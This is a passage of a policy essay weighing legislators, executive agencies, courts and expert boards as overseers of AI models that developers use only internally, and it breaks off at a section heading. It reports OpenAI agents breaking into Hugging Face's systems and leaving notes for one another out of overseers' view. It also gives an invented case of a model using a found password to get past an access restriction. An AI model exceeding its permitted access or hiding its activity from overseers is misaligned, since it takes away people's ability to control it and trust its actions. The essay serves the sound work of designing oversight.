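# Who should oversee secret AI development: legislators, executive officials, judges or expert boards

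## Secret AI development and the four possible overseers

Companies that build frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time) use them in-house before selling access to them, and some models never go on sale. Staff use them to write code, run experiments and help train their successors. A developer's own use of a model is called internal deployment, whether or not the public ever gets access to the model. Much of what a company learns this way is confidential, so anyone who checks on the public's behalf has to see information that they may not freely publish. This overseer could sit in the legislature, in an executive agency, in a court or on an independent board of experts. The United States uses all four to oversee its intelligence agencies. For AI the choice is still open, but it leans toward an executive agency. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026)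 counted three serious frontier AI bills in Congress in early December 2026, all of which would create a new regulator inside the Commerce Department.

### What happens before release

The most advanced models exist first inside the companies that make them, and *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) gives an economic reason why the best ones may stay there. AI researchers are these companies' scarcest and most valuable labor. A developer that automates their work gets better models sooner and uses those to automate more of the work, which widens its lead. At some point it may gain more by keeping its best model to itself than by selling access.

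The automation is well under way. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that AI wrote about 90 percent of the company's code. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites a later Anthropic report that its staff became on average four times as productive with its Mythos Preview model. The same paper disputes the usual definition of internal deployment, which counts only models that nobody outside the company can use. It proposes also counting publicly available models when they run the training pipeline. That seems right, since much of the risk comes from what the model can access.

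An AI model can have broad access inside the company that develops it. Kwon and Casper describe in-house versions without the usual safeguards, including "helpful-only" models that comply with any request. Some can change experimental code, start training runs or use other AI systems, which customers' chatbots cannot do.

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role, according to an OpenAI report quoted in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026). OpenAI's researchers traced the behavior back to early May, when agents struggling with security tasks began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). Nobody outside the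 company could have read those notes. OpenAI did not realize that its agent was responsible until several days after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion, according to a letter from Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, in *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (2026). Banks asked the Treasury Secretary how any new oversight structure would deal with undisclosed models. Writing for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, Toh (2026) argued in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must cover risky uses out of public view as well as public releases.

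### Where the law stops

Once a company releases an AI system, users complain, researchers run tests, competitors probe for weaknesses and reporters write about what they find. Internal use produces none of this evidence, and most legal duties also begin at release. Kwon and Casper found three gaps when they compared four frameworks as they stood in January 2026: the European Union's AI Act with its code of practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act.

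The laws differ in whether they cover models used only inside a company. The federal bill defines "deploy" as giving access outside the developer's custody, so its ban on non-compliant deployment does not apply to a model that never leaves that custody. The two state laws cover internal use, but they require a review of risk assessments before a company uses a model "extensively" in-house, and neither defines that term. The European act covers systems that a company puts into service "for own use", which Kwon and Casper interpret as including most internal models. Andrš likewise warns companies not to assume that in-house systems are out of scope.

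Regulators assess a product at a fixed point and come back later, but an internal model may change every day. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that passes an assessment in January, then is fine-tuned and connected to new tools daily throughout February. By March it may be far more capable, yet the company would not have to make a new disclosure if it judged each small change immaterial. Both the state laws and the European code largely leave that judgment to the company.

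The most important gap for choosing an overseer is in information. The federal bill would let officials demand code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but they would first have to know whom to ask and for what. New York makes large developers register, which identifies the companies but not the models they run internally. Both states require a quarterly summary of the risks from internal use, but not the underlying test data. Europe requires the detailed model reports only when a model goes on the market.

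California's summaries are also confidential. An earlier version of the bill would have made internal-use risk assessments public, but amendments removed that duty and sent summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services instead, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. California therefore already has a modest secret overseer in its executive branch. Sources disagree about how much that office can check. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes an approach, since adopted in New York and Illinois, that trusts companies to manage their risks and gives government the power to verify what they say. Kwon and Casper, however, found no mechanism for independent verification in the California statute. *Trust but Verify* also says that the state must strengthen its capacity for evaluation, which partly concedes the point.

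### Two kinds of secrecy

Most of what an overseer would want to see is a company secret, such as how a developer trains a model, what its own tests found, which tasks it gives the model and how closely people supervise them. Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold this information, since rivals could copy a method, and a thief or a misbehaving model could use a description of the safeguards to get around them. California requires developers to publish safety frameworks but allows redactions for trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains. But nobody needs the government's permission to see a company secret. The company can show it to anyone it likes under a confidentiality agreement, and a statute can require the company to show it to an official. Charnock and colleagues give the example of David Rein, of the evaluation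 group METR, who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found new weaknesses.

Classified information is information that the government restricts by law for national security. Executive Order 13526, from 2009, lets officials classify only what the government owns, produces or controls, so a developer's discovery about its own model is ordinarily not classified, even if it is dangerous. Company secrecy and government secrecy overlap when the government tests a company's model. Under Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, the tests that decide which models count as covered frontier models may be classified. Congress could also pass a law classifying AI research done outside government. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) cites the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent, because it restricts nuclear weapons information even when private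 researchers produce it. Such a law would turn many company secrets into state secrets and change who could serve as an overseer.

Agency officials, congressional staff, court staff, and the members and staff of an oversight board need a security clearance, which is the government's permission to see classified material. Members of Congress and federal judges do not need one because their office gives them access. They still need a reason to see a particular file, and the executive branch has a large say in what reaches a committee. The executive branch also grants clearances, so a president who dislikes a board can leave its members' applications unprocessed. The same tactic works on a senator's technical adviser, though not on a senator or a judge.

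### Four seats and the intelligence model

A congressional committee would question developers in closed session, as the House and Senate intelligence committees question the spy agencies. Its members answer to voters and can propose changing the law if they dislike what they hear.

An executive agency would hire engineers and test the models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, renamed CAISSI in 2026) already does some of this. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give it access to new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).

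A closed court would rule on individual requests. It would be modeled on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, or FISA court, where federal judges decide in secret whether the government may conduct surveillance. Its orders would bind the parties, and its judges would have life tenure. The court could appoint an outside lawyer or expert, called an amicus, to make arguments the judges would otherwise not hear.

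An independent board would consist of specialists serving fixed terms. The nearest American example is the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), which has five seats and whose members have access to classified files on counterterrorism programs.

Three of these examples come from intelligence oversight, for historical reasons. Until the mid-1970s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence* (2018), a few subcommittees nominally oversaw the CIA, and Congress generally trusted the agencies to regulate themselves. Then the press reported that the agencies had spied on Americans who opposed the Vietnam War, and two temporary committees, led by Senator Frank Church and Representative Otis Pike, investigated. The Senate set up a permanent intelligence committee in 1976 and the House did the same in 1977. A later statute required the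 agencies to keep both "fully and currently informed". Congress created the FISA court in 1978 in response to the same scandals, and the privacy board came after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

People who want outsiders to read secret AI files can therefore copy existing institutions. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026), for instance, bases its plan for notifying legislators about autonomous systems on the rules for telling Congress about covert action. This model is worked out in detail and has a long record, but parts of that record are poor. The paper itself warns that the existence of the structure does not make it effective, and the 9/11 Commission went further, calling congressional oversight of intelligence "dysfunctional".

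The comparison also has a major flaw, because intelligence overseers watch government agencies, which Congress created and can defund, while AI overseers would watch private companies. A company owns its secrets, has constitutional protection against unreasonable searches and can take the overseer to court, so Congress would have to write the duty to report, and the penalty for ignoring it, from scratch. The president also commands the intelligence agencies, so an executive official who reviews them is checking his or her own branch. The same official is an outsider to an AI company, at least until the government becomes a major customer for the model or wants it finished quickly.

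### Four tests

Accountability depends on who can replace the overseer and what that person knows when deciding. Voters can remove a senator, but they cannot judge the senator's oversight if they never learn what the senator heard in closed session. Even the rules can be secret. In August 2026, leading developers agreed to a federal framework for reviewing their models. The administration had still not published it by mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unknown, including which models the framework covers.

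Competence here means being able to find what is missing from a briefing, which is harder than following the briefing and is not guaranteed by a technical degree. The overseer has to know that a particular log should exist, ask for it, and notice if it ends a day early. The Hugging Face case suggests how hard this is, since for several days OpenAI could not have told an overseer that its own agent was responsible.

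Independence means independence from both the developer and the president, and an overseer can have one without the other. An agency may take no money from any company and still drop an inquiry at the White House's request. A board that no president can dismiss may depend on experts who hope to work for the companies next. There are few such experts. Three people who wrote or advised on *Trust but Verify* have since moved, one to Anthropic, one to OpenAI and one to the California office that receives the developers' confidential summaries.

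Speed is the time between when an overseer learns of a problem and when it allows, restricts or halts the activity or declines to act. Any earlier delay is a matter of reporting rules, which vary widely. Kwon and Casper list deadlines of 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California for reporting a critical safety incident, and 24 hours in both states if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

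### An invented case

Suppose a developer has an unreleased model that already does much of the company's research. The model proposes experiments, writes the code and starts training runs, and staff review a sample of the results. An engineer reading the logs finds that the model used a password left in a shared file to get around a restriction on which machines it could use. It touched nothing outside the company. The developer cancels the password, concludes that the model was only trying to finish its task, and wants to keep using it because a pause would set the company back weeks against its competitors. Two members of the safety team disagree in writing. The logs and the dissent are company secrets, and the developer's files also include the result of a classified government test of an earlier version.

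California's law requires developers to address a risk like this one, that a model will circumvent internal oversight (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The developer would report the event in its next quarterly summary, or sooner if the event counts as a critical safety incident, but would not have to attach the logs or the dissent. The federal review is voluntary and takes place in the last 30 days before release, and this model has no release date. The developer can therefore continue without outside approval. A secret overseer with real authority would have to decide whether the work may continue, under what conditions, and who else should be told.

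## The case for executive agencies

Advocates of an executive overseer point first to the resources and powers the executive branch already has. It employs people who test models, runs computers built for secret work, collects intelligence on who might steal or misuse a model, and enforces laws it could use immediately. A legislative committee, a court or an expert board would have to borrow these resources and powers or take years to acquire them.

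OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal legislation, lists federal assets that it says no company can replicate. They include classified intelligence, secure computing, ties to foreign governments, and expertise in defending against cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear attack. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that states also cannot fully match federal expertise, resources and access.

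Intelligence is probably the hardest of these to find outside executive agencies. Suppose a developer learns that its model can write attack code for one make of industrial controller. How much that matters depends on whether a hostile government is looking for such a weakness, and on which American plants use the controller. The developer almost certainly does not know these things, but the National Security Agency (NSA) may, because it intercepts foreign communications and helps protect government networks.

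The executive can also act before Congress passes a new law. In 2023 the Biden administration used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, to require companies training the largest models to give it information (Fortune, 2026). That duty began at training, so it could cover a model that nobody outside the company had used. President Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025, but the statute remains, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the president can still demand such information. The firm also considers a model with advanced hacking ability a strong candidate for export controls. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* lists government contracts and research funding as other ways to influence companies. However, Congress wrote none of these laws to govern a company's use of its own model, and they are much better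 suited to obtaining information or restricting who gets a model than to setting conditions on work inside a laboratory.

### What CAISI has and lacks

Among civilian agencies, CAISI handles most model testing. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, to help the government evaluate and understand frontier systems.

OpenAI wants CAISI to become the government's main institution for frontier AI safety, but its requests to Congress show that the center is far from ready for that role. The requests include a permanent basis in statute, sufficient funding, faster hiring at competitive pay, a director who reports to a Cabinet-level official, data from the national security agencies, and access to classified computers. OpenAI would add new duties only as CAISI acquired the staff and equipment to perform them.

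The government has secure computers and threat intelligence, but the civilian center that tests models would have to get much of both from other agencies, which qualifies the practical argument for executive oversight. A president can order those agencies to cooperate more easily than a committee chair or judge could. Until a president does so, the national security agencies are the best-equipped overseers in the executive branch, and Executive Order 14409 gives them the leading role.

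### Executive Order 14409, step by step

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Section 3 deals with frontier models.

The process starts with a classified benchmark, a set of secret tests of "advanced cyber capabilities". Three departments write it: Treasury; Homeland Security, through its cybersecurity agency, CISA; and Defense (which the administration calls the Department of War), through the director of the NSA. They consult several White House officials and, through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department. The order never mentions CAISI, which is part of NIST. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives the deadline as August 1. Treasury is an unusual choice to help lead the work. Horizon Launchpad's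 *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* describes it as relatively new to AI, with little public information about which of its offices will take part or what capacity they have.

The NSA director then decides what counts as a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others from the Department of War. Read literally, the order's wording gives the director power over the threshold. Wilson Sonsini takes it to cover the decision on each model as well, as do most commentators. The order does not define advanced cyber capabilities or set a time limit for an answer, and it has the government share assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a developer that disagrees has little basis for a challenge. It also cannot sue under the order, because section 5 provides that the order creates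 no enforceable rights.

Developers take part voluntarily. A company may ask whether a model under development meets the threshold. It may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". It may also help the government choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure. Earlier drafts reportedly had a 90-day window. Because the 30 days come before the release to partners, officials may see a model well before the public does. The order requires protections for confidentiality and intellectual property during that time.

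Some steps in this process are more voluntary than others. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected in Breaking Defense (2026) that a company can refuse to hand over access but has no way to decline the label. He reads the text correctly, but this is less alarming for an unreleased model, since the NSA can hardly score a model it cannot run. Once a model is on sale, the NSA can test it as any customer could.

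Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models. The order falls far short of what Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, had described a month earlier, when he compared the planned system to drug approval, with models released only after someone had proved them safe. However, Section 5 preserves agencies' existing authority under other laws, so an administration that wants to go further can still use the Defense Production Act and export controls.

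Some observers think the executive branch already controls which frontier models are released. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington policy nonprofit that favors enforceable federal rules, wrote in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes regulation, told Nolan that the government was building a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors. The two would disagree about most AI laws, so their agreement here is some evidence that they are right. If so, developers need permission in practice but have no published standard to meet.

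### Models that stay inside the company

The order covers a model used only in-house only if the developer submits it. A company can ask about a model under development, so an unreleased model is eligible for the label. But the access window depends on a planned release, so it does not apply if a company intends to keep its best model for its own research. The benchmark also measures only cyber capabilities, so a model could evade its supervisors while running experiments and still stay below the threshold because it was mediocre at hacking.

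Press reports suggest that the framework written under the order goes a little further. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), employees would have limited access to a model during the 30-day review, and the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. Nolan understood this as a limit on the company's own staff. The framework is still unpublished, and these accounts rest on unnamed sources.

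Even if the reports are accurate, the limit would apply late in development. Officials reportedly told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible, and by then a model may have been writing the company's code for months. Campus Technology, citing Politico, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also asked to be free to run comparison tests during development without government interference, and that the White House agreed. The limit could also discourage developers from volunteering models their research depends on, because they would lose some use of them for up to a month.

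### OpenAI's evaluator and Anthropic's regulator

In June 2026 two leading developers published plans for a stronger executive role. The plans differ most on whether the government should have final authority.

OpenAI's blueprint would require the most capable models to be evaluated by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) before public release, once the center is ready. CAISI would test the model and its safeguards and recommend changes, but it could not approve or block a release. The developer would make that decision, publish the findings and explain its response. Congress would set a deadline for the evaluation, and if CAISI missed it for lack of staff or hardware, the company could release the model without penalty. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank that annotated the blueprint, observed that the strength of the requirement therefore depends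 on CAISI's capacity. Under this plan, a government could weaken oversight by cutting the center's budget, without changing the law.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the government to be able to stop dangerous models much as it grounds unsafe airplanes, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block* (2026). Anthropic's detailed plan, the *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), is more cautious than that comparison suggests. An airliner needs a certificate before it carries passengers, whereas the framework would have companies publish risk reports and hire independent evaluators. It then offers lawmakers a range of options for giving an agency power to act on those reports and evaluations.

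The rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. In the strongest version, the agency could act on four kinds of violation: the company failed to complete or publish a required document; its evaluator was unqualified or had a stake in the result; the evaluator had too little time or access; or the company or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards in place. The agency could then seek fines or a ban on deploying further models until the company fixed the problem. In extreme cases, it could seek to restrict a model already in use.

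The two plans differ in what happens when the government is short of staff. OpenAI's plan allows a company to release its model if CAISI is late. Anthropic's plan requires the company to ensure a proper evaluation, and a rushed or missing one is grounds for action against it. An understaffed agency might still fail to bring a case, but the company could not use the agency's delay to justify a release.

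Both plans address internal use to some extent. OpenAI would require evaluation only before public release, but it would also have CAISI-certified assessors periodically examine the largest developers and report their findings to CAISI, with "highly capable internal deployments" among the first priorities. Anthropic would require a public risk report at least every six months, covering any in-house model substantially riskier than those on sale. The independent evaluator would see an unredacted version. It is less clear whether the power to ban a "deployment" extends to a company's own use. The framework refers to models that a developer "deploys internally", which favors a broad reading, but a law would have to make this explicit.

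### What state agencies already receive

California and New York are ahead of Washington in one respect, because the quarterly summaries they require are due whether or not a release is planned. California's go to the Office of Emergency Services, which otherwise coordinates the response to fires and earthquakes, and New York's go to an office in its Department of Financial Services, which otherwise supervises banks and insurers. Both agencies have long handled sensitive information from companies, but they have neither the classified intelligence nor the history of testing frontier models that the case for a federal agency depends on.

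A federal law could close this reporting channel. OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws on frontier safety risks once a comprehensive national framework covers the same risks. Anthropic would accept this only if the federal regime matched or exceeded the strongest measures in its own proposal. If Congress overrode state laws before certified assessors began work, there might be no government body receiving routine reports on models that developers use only internally.

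### The Clayton task force

The most direct attempt to oversee AI through existing law began on October 4, 2026, when President Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force". The Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) also lists as members Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Days before the announcement, Trump had hosted AI executives and said they had signed a voluntary accord under which the industry would in effect police itself.

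The White House AI task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (AFP, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'*, 2026). It adopted its charter at its first meeting, in mid-October (Gold, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, 2026). Clayton told CNBC that the meeting had also set up protocols, a risk study and several committees (Reuters, *US’s AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, 2026). The task force also told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

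*The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) reports that the group's approach is to use current law to make companies behave responsibly. Ferguson's presence makes this credible, because Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets his commission order companies to answer questions under oath. In 2024, the FTC used that power to ask OpenAI and Anthropic about their deals with large cloud companies. It could use a similar order to ask every frontier developer what its unreleased models are being used for.

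The group's results so far are organizational. Its report is not due until about February 2027. In early December a supporter, Frances Townsend, was still writing about what the group had "a chance" to do, in an article featured in RealClearPolitics' *White House's New SI Force Should Be Used To Win* (2026). The group must also reconcile Cabinet factions that *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes as "fiercely divided". An executive branch can contain several would-be overseers with different aims, and the president decides which prevails.

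### The stray password

One example is the developer whose unreleased model used a password from a shared file to get around a restriction. Under Executive Order 14409, the government learns of this only if the company tells it. Even then, the benchmark would measure how well the model hacks, but the two dissenting members of the safety team are worried about how well anyone supervises it.

OpenAI's plan would do somewhat better. A certified assessor might find the logs at the next periodic review and inform CAISI, which could recommend tighter controls. Anthropic's plan sets a 15-day deadline for reporting critical safety incidents. These include a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The company could argue that its model used a password it had found and deceived nobody. Such disputes can last for years. The Institute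 for Security and Technology notes that a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. The two dissenters could go to the agency themselves, since both plans protect whistleblowers.

The case for an executive agency is clearest if it has the powers its advocates want. Its engineers could demand the complete logs, copy the model to a secure machine and leave similar passwords where it could find them a few hundred times, to learn whether the event was a fluke. Staff with clearances could compare the classified result of the earlier government test with the company's files and ask the NSA whether a foreign service had been trying to steal the model. Within days, the agency might let the research continue on fewer machines, with a person approving each new training run.

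No federal statute clearly lets an agency impose those conditions today. The administration can act quickly with cruder means, as it did in June 2026 when it barred foreigners from using an Anthropic model. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* warned that the rule might make developing frontier models illegal, given how many foreigners work at the leading companies. A rule that broad would stop our developer's research without revealing why the model took the password.

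### When the overseer wants the model

Critics of oversight by executive agencies argue that an agency that wants the technology is a poor judge of it. The NSA looks for weaknesses in other countries' software, so a model that finds them quickly is valuable to it. The Pentagon's technology chief sits on the task force. The order says that the government will work with industry to "rapidly" deploy the best and most secure technology. An official in this position might excuse a risk to get the model sooner, or treat a supplier more gently than that supplier's rival. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) adds that cuts to agencies and the administration's openness to outside interests undermine trust in its oversight.

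One reply is to give oversight to a different part of the executive. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, told Nolan that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". The three bills that would put a regulator in the Commerce Department follow the same reasoning. A civilian regulator has less use for a hacking tool. But it would still depend on the NSA for intelligence and perhaps for secure computers, so the NSA could choose which threats to tell it about.

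OpenAI's blueprint guards against an evaluator's bias by separating testing from the decision to release a model. An evaluator that cannot block a release cannot hold back a company it dislikes, and publishing its work lets others check it. This protection is weaker for models used internally, because the periodic assessments go to CAISI and the blueprint does not require anyone to publish them.

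Anthropic would limit the agency's discretion. Under its suggested safeguards, the agency could act only on the listed violations, not on its own view of the risk. It would have to hold equally capable models to the same standard, and might have to persuade a court before any penalty took effect. In an emergency it could act first, but the measure would lapse if a court did not uphold it. Under these limits, an agency that discovered a danger through classified intelligence could not act on that knowledge alone, although access to such intelligence is one of the main reasons for choosing the executive. Anthropic suggests that a government body might eventually do the independent evaluations itself, which would restore some of that advantage but also bring back some of the conflict of interest.

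Most of these safeguards also protect developers from an agency that is too harsh. Critics worry at least as much that an agency will be too lenient because it needs the model, and a court cannot rule on a case that the agency never brings. Anthropic's framework has one provision that helps, under which the independent evaluator would publish a review of each risk report and say whether it disagreed with the company about the level of risk. An agency could still do nothing, but people outside the executive branch would know it had been warned.

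## The case for congressional committees

If an executive agency does nothing about a warning that a model is dangerous, Congress can call in the agency's director and ask why. Congress also sets the agency's budget and writes the laws it enforces, and no president can dismiss a member of either chamber. Committees include the opposition party, so someone in a closed hearing usually stands to gain by finding what the administration missed. Judges and board members may be just as independent of the president, but voters did not choose them, and they cannot rewrite a law after seeing it fail.

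The Senate intelligence committee gives the minority party a substantial share of its seats and staff money. Rules the Senate adopted in 2004 gave the majority eight seats and the minority seven, and gave the minority's vice chairman 40 percent of the money for hiring staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. They also funded one professional aide for each member, so a minority senator can review a secret file with an adviser the chairman did not pick.

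### What a committee can demand

The agencies must report to the intelligence committees without being asked, so the committees do not have to guess what to request. The U.S. Code's *General congressional oversight provisions* require the agencies to keep both committees "fully and currently informed," including about significant activities they are planning, and require the president to report illegal activities promptly. But the agencies do not need the committees' approval before starting an activity.

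The duty covers what government agencies do and what others do "for or on behalf of" them. It applies when a developer builds a hacking tool for the NSA, but not when the developer uses its own model to train the next one, which may matter far more. If Congress extended the duty to companies, it would have to define a significant planned activity inside a laboratory. One candidate is the first time a company lets a model start training runs without a person's approval.

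Without such a law, a committee has to request information, and it can back up the request with a subpoena. The Supreme Court upheld this power over private citizens in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927), which concerned a bank president who had ignored a Senate summons. The inquiry must serve a legislative purpose, which is easy to show while AI bills are pending, and trade secrecy is not in itself a ground for refusal. The committee can hear witnesses in closed session. A determined committee can obtain a great deal of information over several years, as the Senate did for its report on CIA torture.

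Enforcement is slower and less certain. Defying a subpoena is a crime, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, so a company on good terms with the president might take the risk. The Senate can sue a private company to make it comply, but that may take months. The minority usually cannot issue a subpoena over the chairman's objection. The opposition can ask awkward questions at any time, but it can compel answers only if it controls the chamber or persuades some of the majority.

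Members of both parties will press a powerful technology company when the subject is in the news. In early December 2026, they questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in both chambers about whether the company's chips had reached China through a customer called Megaspeed. Hashim and colleagues thought subpoenas for Nvidia's board were likely. Congress pays less attention to subjects that are out of the news. A scholar quoted by the Congressional Research Service counted five times when a scandal or failure had shocked Congress into vigorous oversight of intelligence, from the Church inquiry to the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Oversight between those episodes was mostly half-hearted.

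Developers also brief legislators voluntarily. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that its chief executive, Sam Altman, would meet lawmakers and administration officials the following week to discuss its next family of models, including how they would affect work, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI’s Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models* (2026). In such meetings the company chooses the topics, so a legislator who does not already suspect a problem is unlikely to hear of one.

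### The Gang of Eight

The president may limit notice of the most sensitive covert actions to eight members of Congress, known as the Gang of Eight. They are the party leaders in each chamber and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. Congress created this option in 1980, after President Carter told neither committee in advance about the attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* recounts that Senator Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, wanted future presidents to tell a small group so that at least somebody in Congress would know.

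The law has since become stricter. Under the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, the president must explain in writing why the circumstances are extraordinary enough to limit access, and must give the other committee members a general description. After 180 days, the president must either give the full committees access or explain to the eight in writing why the limit is still essential.

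A similar group for AI has some appeal, because a company might tell eight people about a training method that it would never describe to two full committees and their staff, and each party would always have four of the eight seats. But restricted briefings work badly for technical subjects. Critics cited in *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* object that members cannot take notes, consult their lawyers or discuss the matter with committee colleagues. The Congressional Research Service (2019) describes briefings of congressional leaders that leave no written record. A senator who learned in such a briefing that a model had got around an access control could not ask an engineer afterward whether this was routine or alarming. Senator Jay Rockefeller complained of a similar difficulty after a 2003 briefing on surveillance.

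Supporters of the arrangement reply that the eight can object directly to the president and can persuade their colleagues to cut off funds. The threat of a cutoff is real for the CIA, which pays for new covert actions from a reserve that Congress refills each year, but much weaker for a developer whose research money comes from investors and customers.

### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Congress once gave a single committee great power over a secret technology. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to run the nuclear program and a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to oversee the commission. Some members of Congress were uneasy about what Representative Clare Boothe Luce called the commission's "vast dictatorial domestic powers", which may explain why they accepted such a strong committee. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission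 Recommendations* describes the committee's history. It was written in 2004, after the 9/11 Commission had suggested the committee as a model for overseeing intelligence.

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had nine senators and nine representatives, and no party could hold more than five of the nine seats from either chamber. All atomic energy bills went to it. It was the only permanent joint committee of modern times that could send legislation to the floor, and when the House and Senate passed different versions, its members negotiated the compromise. The Atomic Energy Commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed", a phrase Congress later reused for the intelligence committees. In 1954 Congress extended this duty to the Defense Department's atomic work and required every other agency to supply atomic information on request.

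The joint committee also had staff who could use the information. Most committees at the time could employ four professionals and six clerks, while the joint committee could hire whatever experts it thought necessary and averaged about 20 staff. Legislators outside the committee saw much less information. Senator Stuart Symington served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years without learning how many atomic weapons the country had or where they were. He found out after joining the joint committee in 1971.

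The joint committee used its access to influence decisions before they were final. From 1951 the AEC had to submit certain plans, such as sharing restricted data with other countries, and wait, typically 30 or 45 days, before acting. The committee often got its way without a formal objection. One scholar credited it with the decision to build the hydrogen bomb, with saving the first nuclear submarine from hostile admirals, and with almost all of the civilian nuclear power program. When the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, withheld information because he considered his advice to President Eisenhower confidential, the committee fought him, and in 1958 he declined another term. His successor, John McCone, had to assure the committee that he shared its view of how to run the agency before it would back him.

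This record answers the common objection that legislators cannot master a secret technical program. But the committee also strongly wanted the program to succeed. Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal, whose 1961 study is the main scholarly account, wrote that the committee's essence was a "positive sense of mission". In a pamphlet about its own work, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1974) listed the hydrogen bomb and the fast breeder reactor among projects it had "expedited and supported". It described its "watchdog" function as making sure the program made adequate progress and spent public money wisely, and did not mention safety in that description.

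By then commercial reactors were coming into service, and critics complained that the AEC was both promoting nuclear power and regulating it. The joint committee was a poor check on this conflict of interest because it had the same one. Symington was shocked by how much influence Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion program, had within the committee. In 1976 Common Cause, a public advocacy group, called the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". Congress had already broken up the AEC, and in 1977 it abolished the committee too and transferred the right to be kept informed to the ordinary committees with jurisdiction over nuclear matters.

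Secrecy had made the problem harder to correct. Green and Rosenthal found that the committee and the executive settled many important questions by private negotiation, and that the rest of Congress, which knew little about the subject, almost always followed the committee when it was united. An AI committee that learned its subject from developers could develop the same problem, especially if it came to regard their success as a national goal. Keeping separate House and Senate committees, as opponents of a joint intelligence committee prefer, would offer some protection because a developer would have to win over both.

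A new joint committee would probably also be weaker than the old one. Most legislators in the 1950s were content to leave atomic energy to specialists, but many of today's members have their own AI bills. The old committee never had to operate while different parties controlled the House and Senate. Its power over the AEC came partly from approving the agency's programs and confirming its commissioners, which Congress cannot do for a private company.

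### Why a committee cannot order a halt

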